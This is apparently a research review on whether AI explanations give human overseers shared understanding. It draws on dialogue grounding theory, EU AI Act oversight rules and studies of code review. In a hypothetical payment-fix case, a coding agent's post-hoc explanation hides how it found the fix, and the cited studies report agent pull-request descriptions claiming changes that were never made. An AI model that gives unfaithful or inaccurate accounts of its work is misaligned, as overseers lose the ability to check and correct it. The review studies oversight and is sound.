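# Do AI explanations give human overseers a real shared understanding?

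## What overseers need from an AI's explanation

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of people who watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. An overseer is a person responsible for checking, approving or correcting what such a system does. A software developer who reviews code that an AI model wrote is one. So is a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses that colleagues reach with a program for spotting bleeding on head scans, and so is a safety researcher who reads the log of an AI agent to see whether it did anything outside its task. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools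 such as a file editor or a command line.)

Overseers rarely have time to retrace all of the system's work, so they rely on explanations, which the system itself often writes. A fluent explanation can still leave the overseer with a wrong understanding, or with little more than an impression that things are in order. Dialogue researchers set a higher standard for shared understanding, called the grounding criterion, which requires the listener to show that they understand well enough for the purpose at hand. It is not obvious that an AI's explanation meets this criterion.

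### An approved change to a payment system

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice for one order, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent edits the payment system and submits the change, explaining that when the bank answers late, the shop's software assumes the charge failed and sends it again. The agent says that every repeat now carries the original charge's reference number, so the bank can recognise and ignore it, and that all tests pass. The reviewer, another developer who must approve the change before it goes live, reads the explanation, writes "makes sense" and approves the change.

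The reviewer may have misread an accurate explanation. It covers charges that the software repeats on its own when the bank replies late, but the reviewer takes it to mean that the shop can no longer charge anyone twice. The reviewer therefore overlooks that a customer who presses "pay" twice still creates two separate charges.

Alternatively, the explanation may not describe why the agent made the change. Suppose the agent tried one edit after another until a failing test passed, and only then wrote the explanation about late bank replies. The edit it kept builds each reference number from the card and the amount, so the bank now discards a customer's second, genuine purchase at the same price. A reviewer could understand the whole explanation and never think to check for this. Researchers would call the explanation unfaithful because it doesn't match what caused the model's output, even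 though each sentence in it about the code is true.

It is also possible that the reviewer understood the explanation and that the explanation was faithful, but nobody checked. A confused reviewer would have typed the same two words just as readily, and a false explanation would have looked just as reasonable. Neither the agent nor the reviewer has evidence that the explanation was both accurate and understood, so if the double charges stop, the approval was right by luck.

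A misreading and an unfaithful explanation need different remedies. Asking the reviewer what happens when a customer presses "pay" twice would reveal the misreading, but it wouldn't reveal an unfaithful explanation, and plainer wording might even make one more convincing. To detect an unfaithful explanation, somebody has to compare it with evidence of how the agent worked.

### The explanations overseers receive

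Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they answer. This text appeals to overseers because the model produces it on the way to the answer and draws on it, though experiments have shown that it can mislead readers about what decided the outcome. Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers cannot read it. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw text of its Claude models' reasoning. A different model writes a summary, which the interface for the newest models leaves out unless the customer asks for it. Someone who thinks they are reading Claude's reasoning is therefore reading this summary. Anthropic says that it preserves the key ideas, but readers cannot check it against the original. OpenAI's programming interface also leaves out the reasoning text, including for its current GPT-6.2 Astra.

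Other explanations, such as the payment agent's message, come after the answer or the action. Developers submit a code change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before the change joins the main code, and a coding agent usually writes the description. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi et al., 2026) points out that reviewers tend to get this description and the diff, a line-by-line record of what changed. They often do not get the history of what the agent inspected, which attempts failed and how it tested the result.

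In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well descriptions matched the code in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They found a clear mismatch in 1.7% of them, with rates from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. Among 432 descriptions that annotators had judged partly or wholly inconsistent with the code, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. The 1.7% figure is rough because the score relied on surface signs, such as whether a pull request whose description mentions tests also changes a test file. In a hand-labelled sample, the score caught only about 55% of the real mismatches. The agents also date from before 2026. More important for oversight, the study compared descriptions with the code and not with what caused the agent to write it, so the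 payment agent's description would have passed.

The log of an agent's run could fill part of that gap. In the payment case, it would show the string of failed edits. Estes and colleagues listed eleven things that reviewers want to know, including the reason for a change, the alternatives to it and the evidence that it works, and asked which of them a log can supply. A log directly shows only which agent, model and instructions produced the change. For most of the other items, it contains signals that the reviewer must interpret, and raw logs are often too long to read during a review. They also mix the recorded results of commands with the agent's own commentary. Estes and colleagues want any summary for reviewers to label that commentary as the agent's explanation, so that nobody mistakes it for observed fact.

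Finally, an overseer may get answers to questions. Reviewers of human-written code have long learned the reasons for a change, and the alternatives to it, by asking the author. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an AI chat assistant that answers a reviewer's questions and cites the exact code that supports each answer. The assistant works from the description, the original task and the code, so it could tell the payment reviewer what the new code does, but it would have little basis for explaining why the agent wrote it.

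A one-shot explanation gives the reader no chance to question it and the AI no chance to check what the reader understood. Pull-request descriptions and summaries of reasoning text are normally one-shot. An interactive explanation is one the reader can steer, by anything from clicking through the steps of an argument to open conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe a demanding version in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Over many turns, the model works out what the user knows and has misunderstood, and offers clarifications unasked. The researchers concede that the method depends on a cooperative model and may miss what a deceptive one hides, and they think inspecting a model's internals may be a better fit for high-stakes safety work. Conversation offers more chances to catch a misreading, but it does not make the model's account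 of itself true. A reviewer who only replies "makes sense" has in effect received a one-shot explanation.

### Why approval without understanding weakens oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. The approval step gives the payment reviewer that control, but without understanding, the reviewer can't tell when to use it and will approve whatever reads well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds a third condition, that the overseer stays motivated to do the job attentively.

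An empty approval can also cause harm. The company's records now show that a second person checked the payment code. Colleagues may skip checks they would have made, and if customers' purchases start to vanish, investigators will start from a false account of why the code is written as it is. The reviewer will take the blame. Gaube and colleagues call the general pattern an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a conceptual paper on human involvement in AI decisions, goes further and does not count a person as an overseer if they must click "approve" on every decision and do so without real judgment.

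Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Such actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reviews. The respondents were recruited through social media and a paid survey panel and described their own habits, so the percentage can't be generalized to the profession.

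### Understanding, agreement, trust and verification

A reviewer who says "makes sense" may be expressing understanding, agreement or trust. A reviewer who understands the payment explanation can say what follows from it, for instance that a late reply from the bank will now lead to one charge, but pressing the button twice will lead to two. Agreement is a judgment that the change is right. A reviewer can understand the explanation and still reject the change, perhaps because they think the shop should ask the bank about the first charge before sending another. They can also agree with a change they have not understood. Trust is a willingness to rely on the agent, and it may come entirely from the twenty earlier changes that caused no trouble rather than from the explanation. Trusting the agent more than the facts justify leads to overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it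 is wrong.

Verification establishes that the result is good without relying on the explanation. The reviewer could simulate a late bank reply on a test system and count the charges without reading the explanation at all. For many purposes that is better evidence than any explanation, and it is a fair objection to the idea that overseers must understand what an AI tells them. Wu and colleagues' respondents seem to take this objection seriously. When asked what would make them give agents more freedom, they wanted reliable agents, and more than half of the answers also called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. But a check covers only what somebody thought to check. A test of late bank replies would pass while the bank kept discarding genuine purchases, and choosing a better test takes some understanding of how the change works. The source of the test also matters,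 and Estes and colleagues want reviewers to see whether a passing check belonged to the project or came from a script the agent wrote for itself.

Code reviewers say they need more than a plausible explanation to approve an AI's work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI-written ones. When asked what evidence would be sufficient for approval, 55.2% chose reasoning through critical cases themselves if the author was an AI, compared with 28.5% if it was a human. Similarly, 43.9% would block an AI-written change over remaining doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. On this account, low trust leads reviewers to verify more.

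These are statements about what reviewers would do, and actual reviews may be less strict. Estes and colleagues cite research in which most pull requests from agents received no review. Rahman and colleagues themselves report other researchers' experiment with 385 developers, in which labelling a code revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on whether people accepted it.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

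The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. These include, as the National Law Review lists them, AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and also AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to supply them in a form that enables overseers to:

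- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

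None of these rules applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late.

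Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. It does not require anyone to check whether an overseer understood a particular output, so a clear one-shot explanation might satisfy the article even if most readers misread it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the clause on automation bias, arguing that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and working context as causes of the bias. There is also some reason to doubt that awareness protects people much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved agent actions without close review more often than the others did, although this correlation may only mean that heavy users both see more incidents and approve actions faster. The payment reviewer probably falls outside these rules, because fixing a shop's double charges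 is not among the listed uses.

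## What dialogue theory requires for shared understanding

The AI Act does not specify how to check an overseer's understanding, but psychologists have studied how people check each other's understanding in ordinary conversation since the 1980s. They start from common ground, which *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines as everything a group of people believe they share, including knowledge, perceptions and assumptions. A belief that people hold in common is therefore part of their common ground only if they also believe they share it. For example, two friends who each plan to visit the British Museum at noon have no appointment until each also believes the other expects to meet.

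Grounding is the joint process by which people establish that one of them has understood what the other said, so that it can enter their common ground. (AI developers also use the word for tying a model's answers to sources, which is a different matter.)

### Presentation and acceptance

Many earlier theories assumed that a speaker adds to common ground by uttering the right sentence, at least if nobody objects. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) instead proposed the contribution model, in which speaker and listener add to common ground together. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) introduced the model with a recorded conversation. A man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's analysis, the man had at first uttered a question but not yet succeeded in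 asking it, because she had not understood him.

A contribution has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something to the listener. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence that they believe they understand what the speaker meant, and the speaker registers that evidence. The woman's "have a car?" belongs to the acceptance phase. It is a repair, a turn that finds or corrects a misunderstanding, and it let the man clear it up with one word.

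The listener may be in one of four states with respect to all or part of what the speaker said:

- State 0: they did not notice that the speaker said anything.
- State 1: they noticed, but did not hear the words correctly.
- State 2: they heard the words correctly, but did not understand what the speaker meant.
- State 3: they understood what the speaker meant.

For a written explanation, reading takes the place of hearing. The payment reviewer could click "approve" in any of these states, including state 0. A careful reader who wrongly thinks the fix also covers customers who press "pay" twice is in state 2 for that part of the explanation but believes they are in state 3.

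The two people aim to meet the grounding criterion, which is the mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion does not require perfect understanding, which Clark and Brennan think nobody reaches. Because it concerns what the two people believe, both can be satisfied that the listener has understood and still be wrong. How well the criterion protects them from this mistake depends on what they accept as evidence of understanding.

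Taken literally, mutual belief has no end. Ann believes that Bob understood, Bob believes that Ann believes it, and so on. Clark calculates that for two people the first four levels contain 30 propositions, far too many to check while talking. He finds a version by the philosopher David Lewis more plausible as a description of what goes on in people's heads. Lewis's version relies on a shared basis, which is an event that indicates to both people that they both know of it and also indicates the thing in question. A spoken agreement to meet at noon is a good basis for expecting the meeting. The reviewer's "makes sense" is a poor basis because it doesn't show which charges the reviewer thinks the fix covers.

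### What counts as evidence

People could simply assume that a listener has understood unless something goes wrong. Clark and Brennan argue that they would then accept a great deal with little justification, and that in practice they look for positive evidence. It commonly takes one of three forms:

- an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh" or a nod, with which the listener passes up a chance to ask for a repair;
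- a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question;
- continued attention, which a listener shows by looking at the speaker and loses by turning away or looking puzzled.

A next turn is often the most informative of these because it can be wrong. In a conversation that Clark and Schaefer analyse, one speaker asks who evaluates a property, and the other names the building society's surveyor. The first speaker immediately explains that they meant who decides the asking price. Neither would have noticed the misunderstanding if the answer had been too vague to be wrong.

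Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence that a listener has understood, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, a relevant next turn, an acknowledgement, a demonstration such as a paraphrase, and a word-for-word repetition. Traum disputes this order in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*. He argues that a paraphrase is usually better evidence than a repetition because it shows some understanding as well as hearing. He also points out that a listener may carry on in a relevant way out of mere obliviousness. His example of a badly placed acknowledgement is computer users having to click "okay" on an incomprehensible message before they can continue.

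Traum's objections matter for oversight. A reviewer who copies the sentence about reference numbers into the approval note has shown only that they read it. Approving the change is a relevant next turn, but a hurried reviewer would have approved it without any explanation. A reviewer who correctly says what will happen when a customer presses "pay" twice gives better evidence of understanding, because they are unlikely to get that right by accident.

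Requiring evidence of understanding seems to lead to an infinite regress, because if a listener accepts an utterance with another utterance, that one needs acceptance too. Clark and Brennan answer that continued attention and a relevant next turn end the process because they need no separate presentation. Clark and Schaefer add that each acceptance calls for weaker evidence than the one before. In their example, one person reads out the book number "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says thanks and moves on. Traum finds it unclear how to distinguish cases that need little evidence from cases that need none, and he cites a proof that no number of acknowledgements over an unreliable channel can guarantee perfect mutual belief. This rules out certainty, but people can still stop once they understand each other well enough for their purpose.

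People can also mistake a lack of questions for evidence of shared understanding. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), which extends Clark's ideas from conversation to teamwork, describes the fundamental common ground breakdown. In it, one person assumes that a colleague knows something. The colleague doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they are supposed to, so they don't ask. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation and interprets whatever the colleague does after that using the false assumption, until something happens that makes no sense.

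In the payment case, the reviewer thinks the explanation has dealt with customers who press "pay" twice, so they don't ask about it. If the agent has already finished its run, it draws no conclusion from this silence, but colleagues who see an approval without questions may well draw one.

Asking a question does not always help either. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which the crew had to determine whether one wing was leaking fuel or the gauge was faulty. The captain knew that a real leak would unbalance the plane, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer was struggling to keep the plane level but succeeding, and he answered "no". The crew took another ten minutes to confirm the leak. The answer was honest and relevant, but the captain had asked about trouble when he wanted to know about balance. An overseer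 who asks an agent "any problems?" could likewise get an honest answer that omits what the overseer needs to know.

### How much evidence is enough

The grounding criterion depends on the purpose of the conversation. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the phone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would make the number useless. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, imagines someone who emails a friend to arrange lunch. He will want a firm reply before he counts on the meeting if he hates waiting alone in public, but he will need less confirmation if he plans to be at the restaurant's bar anyway.

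Two people in the same conversation can hold different criteria for what counts as understanding. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son to play a game or work a machine. The son thinks he has understood an instruction, but the father still has serious doubts and keeps testing him. When the son says he understands, he is sincere and correct by his own criterion, but that criterion is too low for the purpose.

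An overseer's "yes" has the same weakness. It means that the overseer has understood enough to satisfy themselves, but the decision may require more. The payment reviewer might be satisfied once they understand that the bank can now recognise repeated charges, but to make a decision about customers' money, they also need to know which ones. In the family, the father has the stricter criterion and does the testing, whereas in a code review the person being taught is also in charge, and the agent may have no reason to doubt them. Someone therefore has to set the criterion according to the consequences of a mistake rather than the reviewer's confidence.

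Clark and Brennan argue that people also follow a principle of least collaborative effort, under which they minimise the work that speaker and listener do between them, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. An older principle held that speakers should produce a complete and polished utterance that their listener can take in easily. But offering a rough description and letting the listener help may take a speaker less effort than searching for a perfect one. Speakers also prefer to correct their own mistakes, since a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns.

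An AI model changes this balance of effort between writer and reader because it writes a long explanation in seconds, while the overseer still reads at human speed. Saying "makes sense" is the easiest way for the overseer to accept it. If a misunderstanding later harms a customer, that harm adds no effort to the review itself, so saving effort gives the overseer and the model little reason to look for better evidence of understanding.

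### What the medium allows

The effort that grounding takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties, which they call constraints:

- copresence: the two people share the same physical surroundings;
- visibility: they can see each other;
- audibility: they communicate by speaking;
- cotemporality: one receives a message at roughly the time the other produces it;
- simultaneity: both can send and receive at once;
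- sequentiality: their turns stay in order, without other business in between;
- reviewability: the receiver can go back over the message;
- revisability: the sender can change the message before the other sees it.

Face-to-face conversation has the first six, while letters and email have only the last two.

They also list eleven costs of communicating. Two fall on the speaker, who has to formulate and produce an utterance, and two on the listener, who has to receive and understand it. Both share the costs of starting an exchange, delays, poor timing, changing speakers, pointing things out, mistakes and repairs. The table compares three ways an AI's account can reach an overseer, using the properties and the costs that matter most here. The written report is one-shot, like a pull-request description, and the chat is typed.

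| | Written report | Chat | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence, visibility, audibility | No | No | No |
| Cotemporality | No | Yes, roughly | Only if the overseer watches it appear |
| Simultaneity | No | Usually not | No |
| Sequentiality | No | Yes | No, as there are no turns |
| Reviewability | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the provider shows it |
| Revisability | Yes | Yes, before sending | Limited; the model corrects itself further on |
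| Cost of understanding | Moderate | Low for each turn | High; long and not written for the overseer |
| Cost of changing speakers | High | Low | The text gives the overseer no turn |
| Cost of repair | High | Low, if someone notices the fault | Needs a separate conversation |

A written report suits a reader who wants to study the details, since it stays on the page. However, the writer can't tell whether a silent reader has understood it. Clark and Brennan note that an unanswered email might mean that the other person never got it, did not read it, did not understand it or chose not to reply. Clark considers grounding impossible in newspapers and broadcasts. Reporters get no feedback, so they can only guess who their audience are and what they know. A model that gives a one-shot explanation is in much the same position.

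A reasoning text also differs from a report because it usually isn't designed as a message to the overseer. The overseer is then more like someone overhearing a conversation than someone taking part in it. They may learn a lot, but the text doesn't adjust to what they know.

Showing everyone the same information isn't enough for shared understanding, because people may not know whether the others have noticed it. Klein and colleagues describe a military exercise in which a large screen showed all staff the same map. When a critical event appeared on the map, the brigade commander still radioed a staff member to point it out, because he couldn't tell from the display whether the staff member had noticed. A dashboard that shows an agent's explanation to a whole team leaves its members with the same uncertainty.

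### The payment explanation as a grounded exchange

Suppose the payment agent explains its change in a chat and waits for a response after each part. It starts with the cause: when the bank answers late, the software treats the charge as failed and sends it again. The reviewer asks whether that means the customer may already have paid when the shop's records show a failure. The agent confirms this. The reviewer's question was a demonstration of understanding because it stated a consequence the agent had not mentioned.

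The agent then says that every repeat now carries the original charge's reference number, so the bank can ignore it. "So we can't charge anyone twice any more," the reviewer replies. This is a relevant next turn, and it shows that the reviewer has misunderstood. The agent answers that a customer who presses "pay" twice still creates two charges, each with its own number, and that the fix covers only the repeats the software sends by itself. The reviewer approves the fix but asks for a second change that disables the button after the first press. That request makes sense only if the reviewer has understood the agent's correction.

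After a handful of short messages, the reviewer and the agent each had reason to treat the limit of the fix as understood. They did not ground every detail, such as the format of the reference number, and may not have needed to for this purpose. The reviewer's mistaken summary was the important step because it gave the agent something to correct.

Teach-back, which asks overseers to restate an explanation in their own words, tries to produce such moments deliberately. Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back works well in general. In one of their cases, an assistant who was asked to send a colleague "the presentation" took that to mean the slides and sent nothing else, but the colleague needed all the materials to run the whole session again, including the exercises. They suspect that she would have reported back in detail only if she had been unsure, and then she would have asked anyway.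 They think it would have been better for the person making the request to explain its purpose. This suggests that a coding agent should be told what the reviewer needs to decide, and that restating matters most when the overseer has no doubts.

### What experiments can test

Clark and Schaefer found the theory's two phases throughout a large collection of British conversations, secretly recorded by researchers in and around universities. The transcripts show that people exchange evidence of understanding, but not how much worse they understand each other when they can't exchange it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list experiments that confirmed the theory's predictions, including some on partners with unequal expertise and some comparing partners with overhearers.

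Applied to AI explanations, the theory leads to predictions that could fail:

- A one-shot explanation has a presentation phase but no acceptance phase, so misreadings should survive it more often than they survive a conversation about the same content. Readers should also be less able to tell which parts they have misread.
- Someone who can question the explainer should understand more than someone who receives the same words without being able to interrupt.
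- The benefit should come from exchanging evidence and not from activity as such. Clicking through the steps of an argument should help less than restating it or applying it to a new case, unless the system responds to what the clicks reveal.
- Overseers should ask for more evidence when a mistake would cost more, and when asking is quick and easy.
- An explainer that adapts to the listener's answers should do better than one that gives equally long but fixed replies.

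If people who only read an explanation once did as well on tasks that require understanding as people who also asked questions, those tasks would not need an acceptance phase. A good written explanation might be enough when the material is simple or the readers all know the same things. Dialogue theory allows for such cases because its criterion for shared understanding depends on the purpose, but the theory would then be less useful to overseers.

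### Grounding and truth

Grounding establishes whether the listener understood what the speaker meant, but not whether the speaker was right. Two people can ground a false statement correctly and add it to their common ground, and a lie can deceive a listener only if the listener understands it.

In the version where the payment agent found its fix by trial and error, two equal charges to one card get the same reference number. The chat could still run exactly as before. If the agent answers from its own description without checking the code, it will again say that two presses create two charges with different numbers. The reviewer will understand this correctly but be wrong about the system, because the bank now discards the second charge. The reviewer will also be wrong about how the agent found its fix. The acceptance phase reveals neither error, because both parties are checking the reviewer's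 understanding against the agent's words.

This limit matters less in ordinary conversation when people explain what they mean, because speakers generally know what they were trying to say. Their explanations of what caused their behaviour are less reliable, and AI models' explanations of their own behaviour may be even less so. Kim and colleagues, who propose explanation through conversation, write that models have little understanding of why they sometimes perform well and sometimes badly. Questions can still help if they reveal contradictions or prompt the reviewer to check the code.

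### Whether an AI can be party to common ground

This section has so far treated the payment agent as if it were a human speaker. There are several reasons to doubt that a model can fill that role. One is that common ground consists of shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and a model may have no beliefs to share. If so, a model and its overseer cannot meet the grounding criterion as Clark and his colleagues wrote it, because it requires each party to believe something about the other.

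Clark regards chatbots as "nonstandard agents". In his view, people know that an artificial agent isn't real but act on the pretense that it is a real agent of an unusual type. He argues that chatbots lack two of the sources people use to build common ground. They have no life histories, which limits the personal common ground that comes from joint experience. They also don't belong to communities such as electrical engineers or Lutherans, so a physicist talking to a chatbot can't tell how much physics to take for granted. The argument from history seems weaker for a coding agent that keeps records of its earlier work with the same team. It can look up what the team decided last week, even if it didn't experience the decision as a colleague would.

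Another doubt is that a language model may only be imitating the signs of understanding. Between people, acknowledgements and relevant next turns are evidence of understanding because someone who is lost usually has trouble producing the right ones for long. A language model has learned from enormous amounts of human text, so it can write "exactly, and that's why the retry matters" whether or not it has done anything like checking the reviewer's claim. Experts have not settled how much grounding models actually do. In *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, the slides for a summer-school course, Jokinen and Traum (2026) ask whether language models can do grounding and offer both "No" and "Yes" as answers.

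Klein and colleagues argue that joint activity depends on a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken commitment by each party to support the coordination. The parties let their own immediate goals suffer somewhat, try to detect and repair any loss of common ground, and tell the others if they intend to drop out. For example, a driver who has agreed to lead a friend home will slow down, avoid shortcuts and wait at the lights. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation that existed or was in prospect at the time could fully enter such a compact. They expected that future agents might at best take part as a young child can, taking language literally and with little sense of nuance.

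Their picture of literal-minded software is out of date, since current models handle loose instructions and long conversations. Their point about commitment is harder to dismiss. If a model writes that it will mention anything the reviewer needs to know, the reviewer can't hold it to that promise as they could a colleague, and can only find out whether it does what it said.

Klein and colleagues also report a simulator study that shows what happens when people expect a commitment that a machine doesn't have. Pilots entered altitude limits for a landing into the plane's automation, and air traffic control then moved the landing to a parallel runway. A human copilot would have known that the limits still applied. The automation deleted them when the pilots changed the runway, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed and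 12 noticed too late to keep the plane within the limits.

One functional reply to all these doubts is to apply grounding to computers without first deciding whether they have minds, as Brennan does. She describes a man who tells his computer to copy two files into a folder called "public". The folder doesn't exist, so the system copies the first file to a new file of that name, then overwrites it with the second. It shows its usual prompt and gives no warning. Experienced users learn to list the contents of a folder after each command, which Brennan describes as a way of grounding with an uncooperative system. She argues that it matters little whether people think of a computer as a tool or an agent, and that an interface works well to the extent that it helps user and system exchange evidence about what each has done.

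Klein and colleagues are similarly practical. They cite the computer scientist William Clancey, who argues that words such as "teamwork" and "collaboration" don't suit machines, because true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that allows for personal projects. They sympathise, but keep the words because these ideas help designers build systems that surprise people less. The Basic Compact then becomes a list of requirements for an agent, such as reporting when it is struggling or has abandoned a task.

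The functional reply is good enough for most of what overseers need. The overseer's understanding is a human state, whatever goes on in the model. The model must be sensitive to evidence. It should correct a wrong summary, accept a right one, and change its explanation when the listener is lost. Researchers can test this without settling whether models have beliefs. For example, they can give a model the same conversation twice, once with a correct summary and once with an incorrect one. If the model answers "exactly" both times, it is only imitating acceptance.

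Brennan's example is easier than an AI's explanation in one respect. When her user lists the contents of a folder, the result comes from the same file system that did the copying. A model's reply of "yes, that's how I did it" is only more text, and the overseer still needs to know how that text relates to the original work. The functional reply therefore shows how an AI can help an overseer understand its words, but it doesn't settle whether the explanation is faithful.

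### Explanation as a search for shared knowledge

Even an honest explainer that responds well to the listener has to find something the listener already knows. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models this difficulty mathematically. It represents what each party knows as a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. Neither party can see the other's network. To explain a new concept, the explainer must find a concept they share and connect the new one to it. In one example, an engineer has to explain to a doctor a diagnostic program that combines the results of many decision trees. The doctor might grasp it quickly through the familiar idea of getting second opinions, but the engineer may start with the mathematics and run out of time.

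Truong and colleagues assume favourable conditions. Both parties are honest and want the explanation to succeed. They communicate perfectly, the explainer can put everything it knows into words, and the listener accepts any chain of links, however long. Every concept in the explainer's network connects directly to every other, so no choice leads to a dead end. At each step, the explainer tries one concept and learns whether the listener has it.

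If the explainer's network contains *R* concepts, including the one being explained, and the listener shares *K* of them, the average number of attempts is *R*/(*K* + 1). In a network of 300 concepts, sharing one concept means an average of 150 attempts, sharing 10 means about 27, and sharing 29 means 10. Each additional shared concept therefore helps most when the two share very few.

The parties don't know *K*, so they must judge after each failure whether to continue. The expected gain from one more attempt is the benefit of a successful explanation multiplied by the chance that the next concept is shared. Suppose they start by treating every possible amount of shared concepts as equally likely. Their chance of success on the first attempt is one half. After one failure it drops to about a third, because the failure suggests that they share less than they had hoped. If success would save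 ten minutes and each attempt takes four, the first attempt is worth making because its expected gain is five minutes, but the second is not because its expected gain is only a little over three. Given what they know, they are right to stop after the first failure, even if the next concept would have worked.

People who are confident they share something persist longer. If they are fairly sure about 10 of the 300 concepts overlap, an early failure barely changes that estimate. It also rules out one candidate, so the next attempt looks slightly more promising. After enough failures, their expected gain falls too.

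Truong and colleagues conclude that explanation can fail even under ideal conditions, and that people must then either reject what an expert or an AI tells them or take it on trust. The first conclusion follows from their model. It is also relevant to one-shot explanations, which face a harder problem than any in the model because the writer never learns whether an attempt worked. The writer can only guess at a starting point, or offer several and leave the reader to sort through them.

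The claim that trust is inevitable is less secure. Truong and colleagues' explainer picks concepts without considering the listener, whereas a good teacher starts with what the listener probably knows. The paper also finds that more knowledgeable explainers have less to gain from trying to explain, but this assumes that the amount of shared knowledge stays the same. An AI with ten times as many concepts, and ten times as many in common with the listener, would need about 30 attempts instead of 27. Even an overseer who can't follow an explanation may be able to verify the result. Truong and colleagues allow for this when they recommend that AI systems build a verifiable record of reliability in particular fields, which would give people grounds for trust other than a fluent explanation.

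They also warn that language models may win trust with easy but spurious explanations, and that people may then demand fewer explanations. The warning is plausible, but it does not follow from the mathematics, in which every explainer is honest and every successful explanation is genuine.

### Models that keep track of what the user understands

Kim and colleagues' proposal of agentic interpretability can be seen as a way to make this search better informed. The model tracks what the user knows, while the user develops an idea of how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues cite research on grounding as a guide to how such conversations should use feedback, requests for clarification and confirmations.

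They argue that the model needs a picture of the user. Without one, it could use a great deal of computing to produce the best possible single explanation, which would still meet the user's needs only by luck or sheer length. In the network model, information about the user lets the explainer try the most likely concepts first. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and then sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability.

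The user's picture of the model is what matters for oversight. It can't be observed directly, so Kim and colleagues suggest measuring it by its results, for example by asking users to predict how the model will judge new cases. This test is stricter than asking whether an explanation was clear. It also checks the user's beliefs against the model's behaviour, not just its explanations, so wrong predictions may reveal that a user has accepted a false account.

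The proposal is a position paper with hypothetical examples, and it has serious evaluation problems. Because the user's replies shape the explanation, no two people receive the same one, which makes it difficult to repeat an experiment or tell which part of a conversation helped. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's representation of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. Information about what confuses a reviewer helps a model explain, but it could also help the model reassure the reviewer without explaining anything.

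Conversations also leave little for others to inspect. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model end by writing a summary for the user to check, like the minutes of a meeting. This gives the user another chance to catch a misunderstanding, but a manager or investigator who reads the summary later gets a one-shot explanation, without the understanding that the user and the model worked out together.

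Their most useful idea for checking faithfulness is "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to a model while altering its internal workings, for instance by switching off a component, and ask it to explain what had changed. They compare this to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery to find out what each area does. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers had made and could observe.

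## How to test whether an overseer has understood

Kim and colleagues suggest asking people to predict a model's judgments, which is one of several ways to test understanding. Some tests measure felt understanding, meaning how well people say or believe they have understood. Others measure tested understanding, meaning how well people do on a task that requires understanding. The payment reviewer, who misread the explanation but felt sure of their reading, scores high on felt understanding and low on tested understanding.

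### Self-rating

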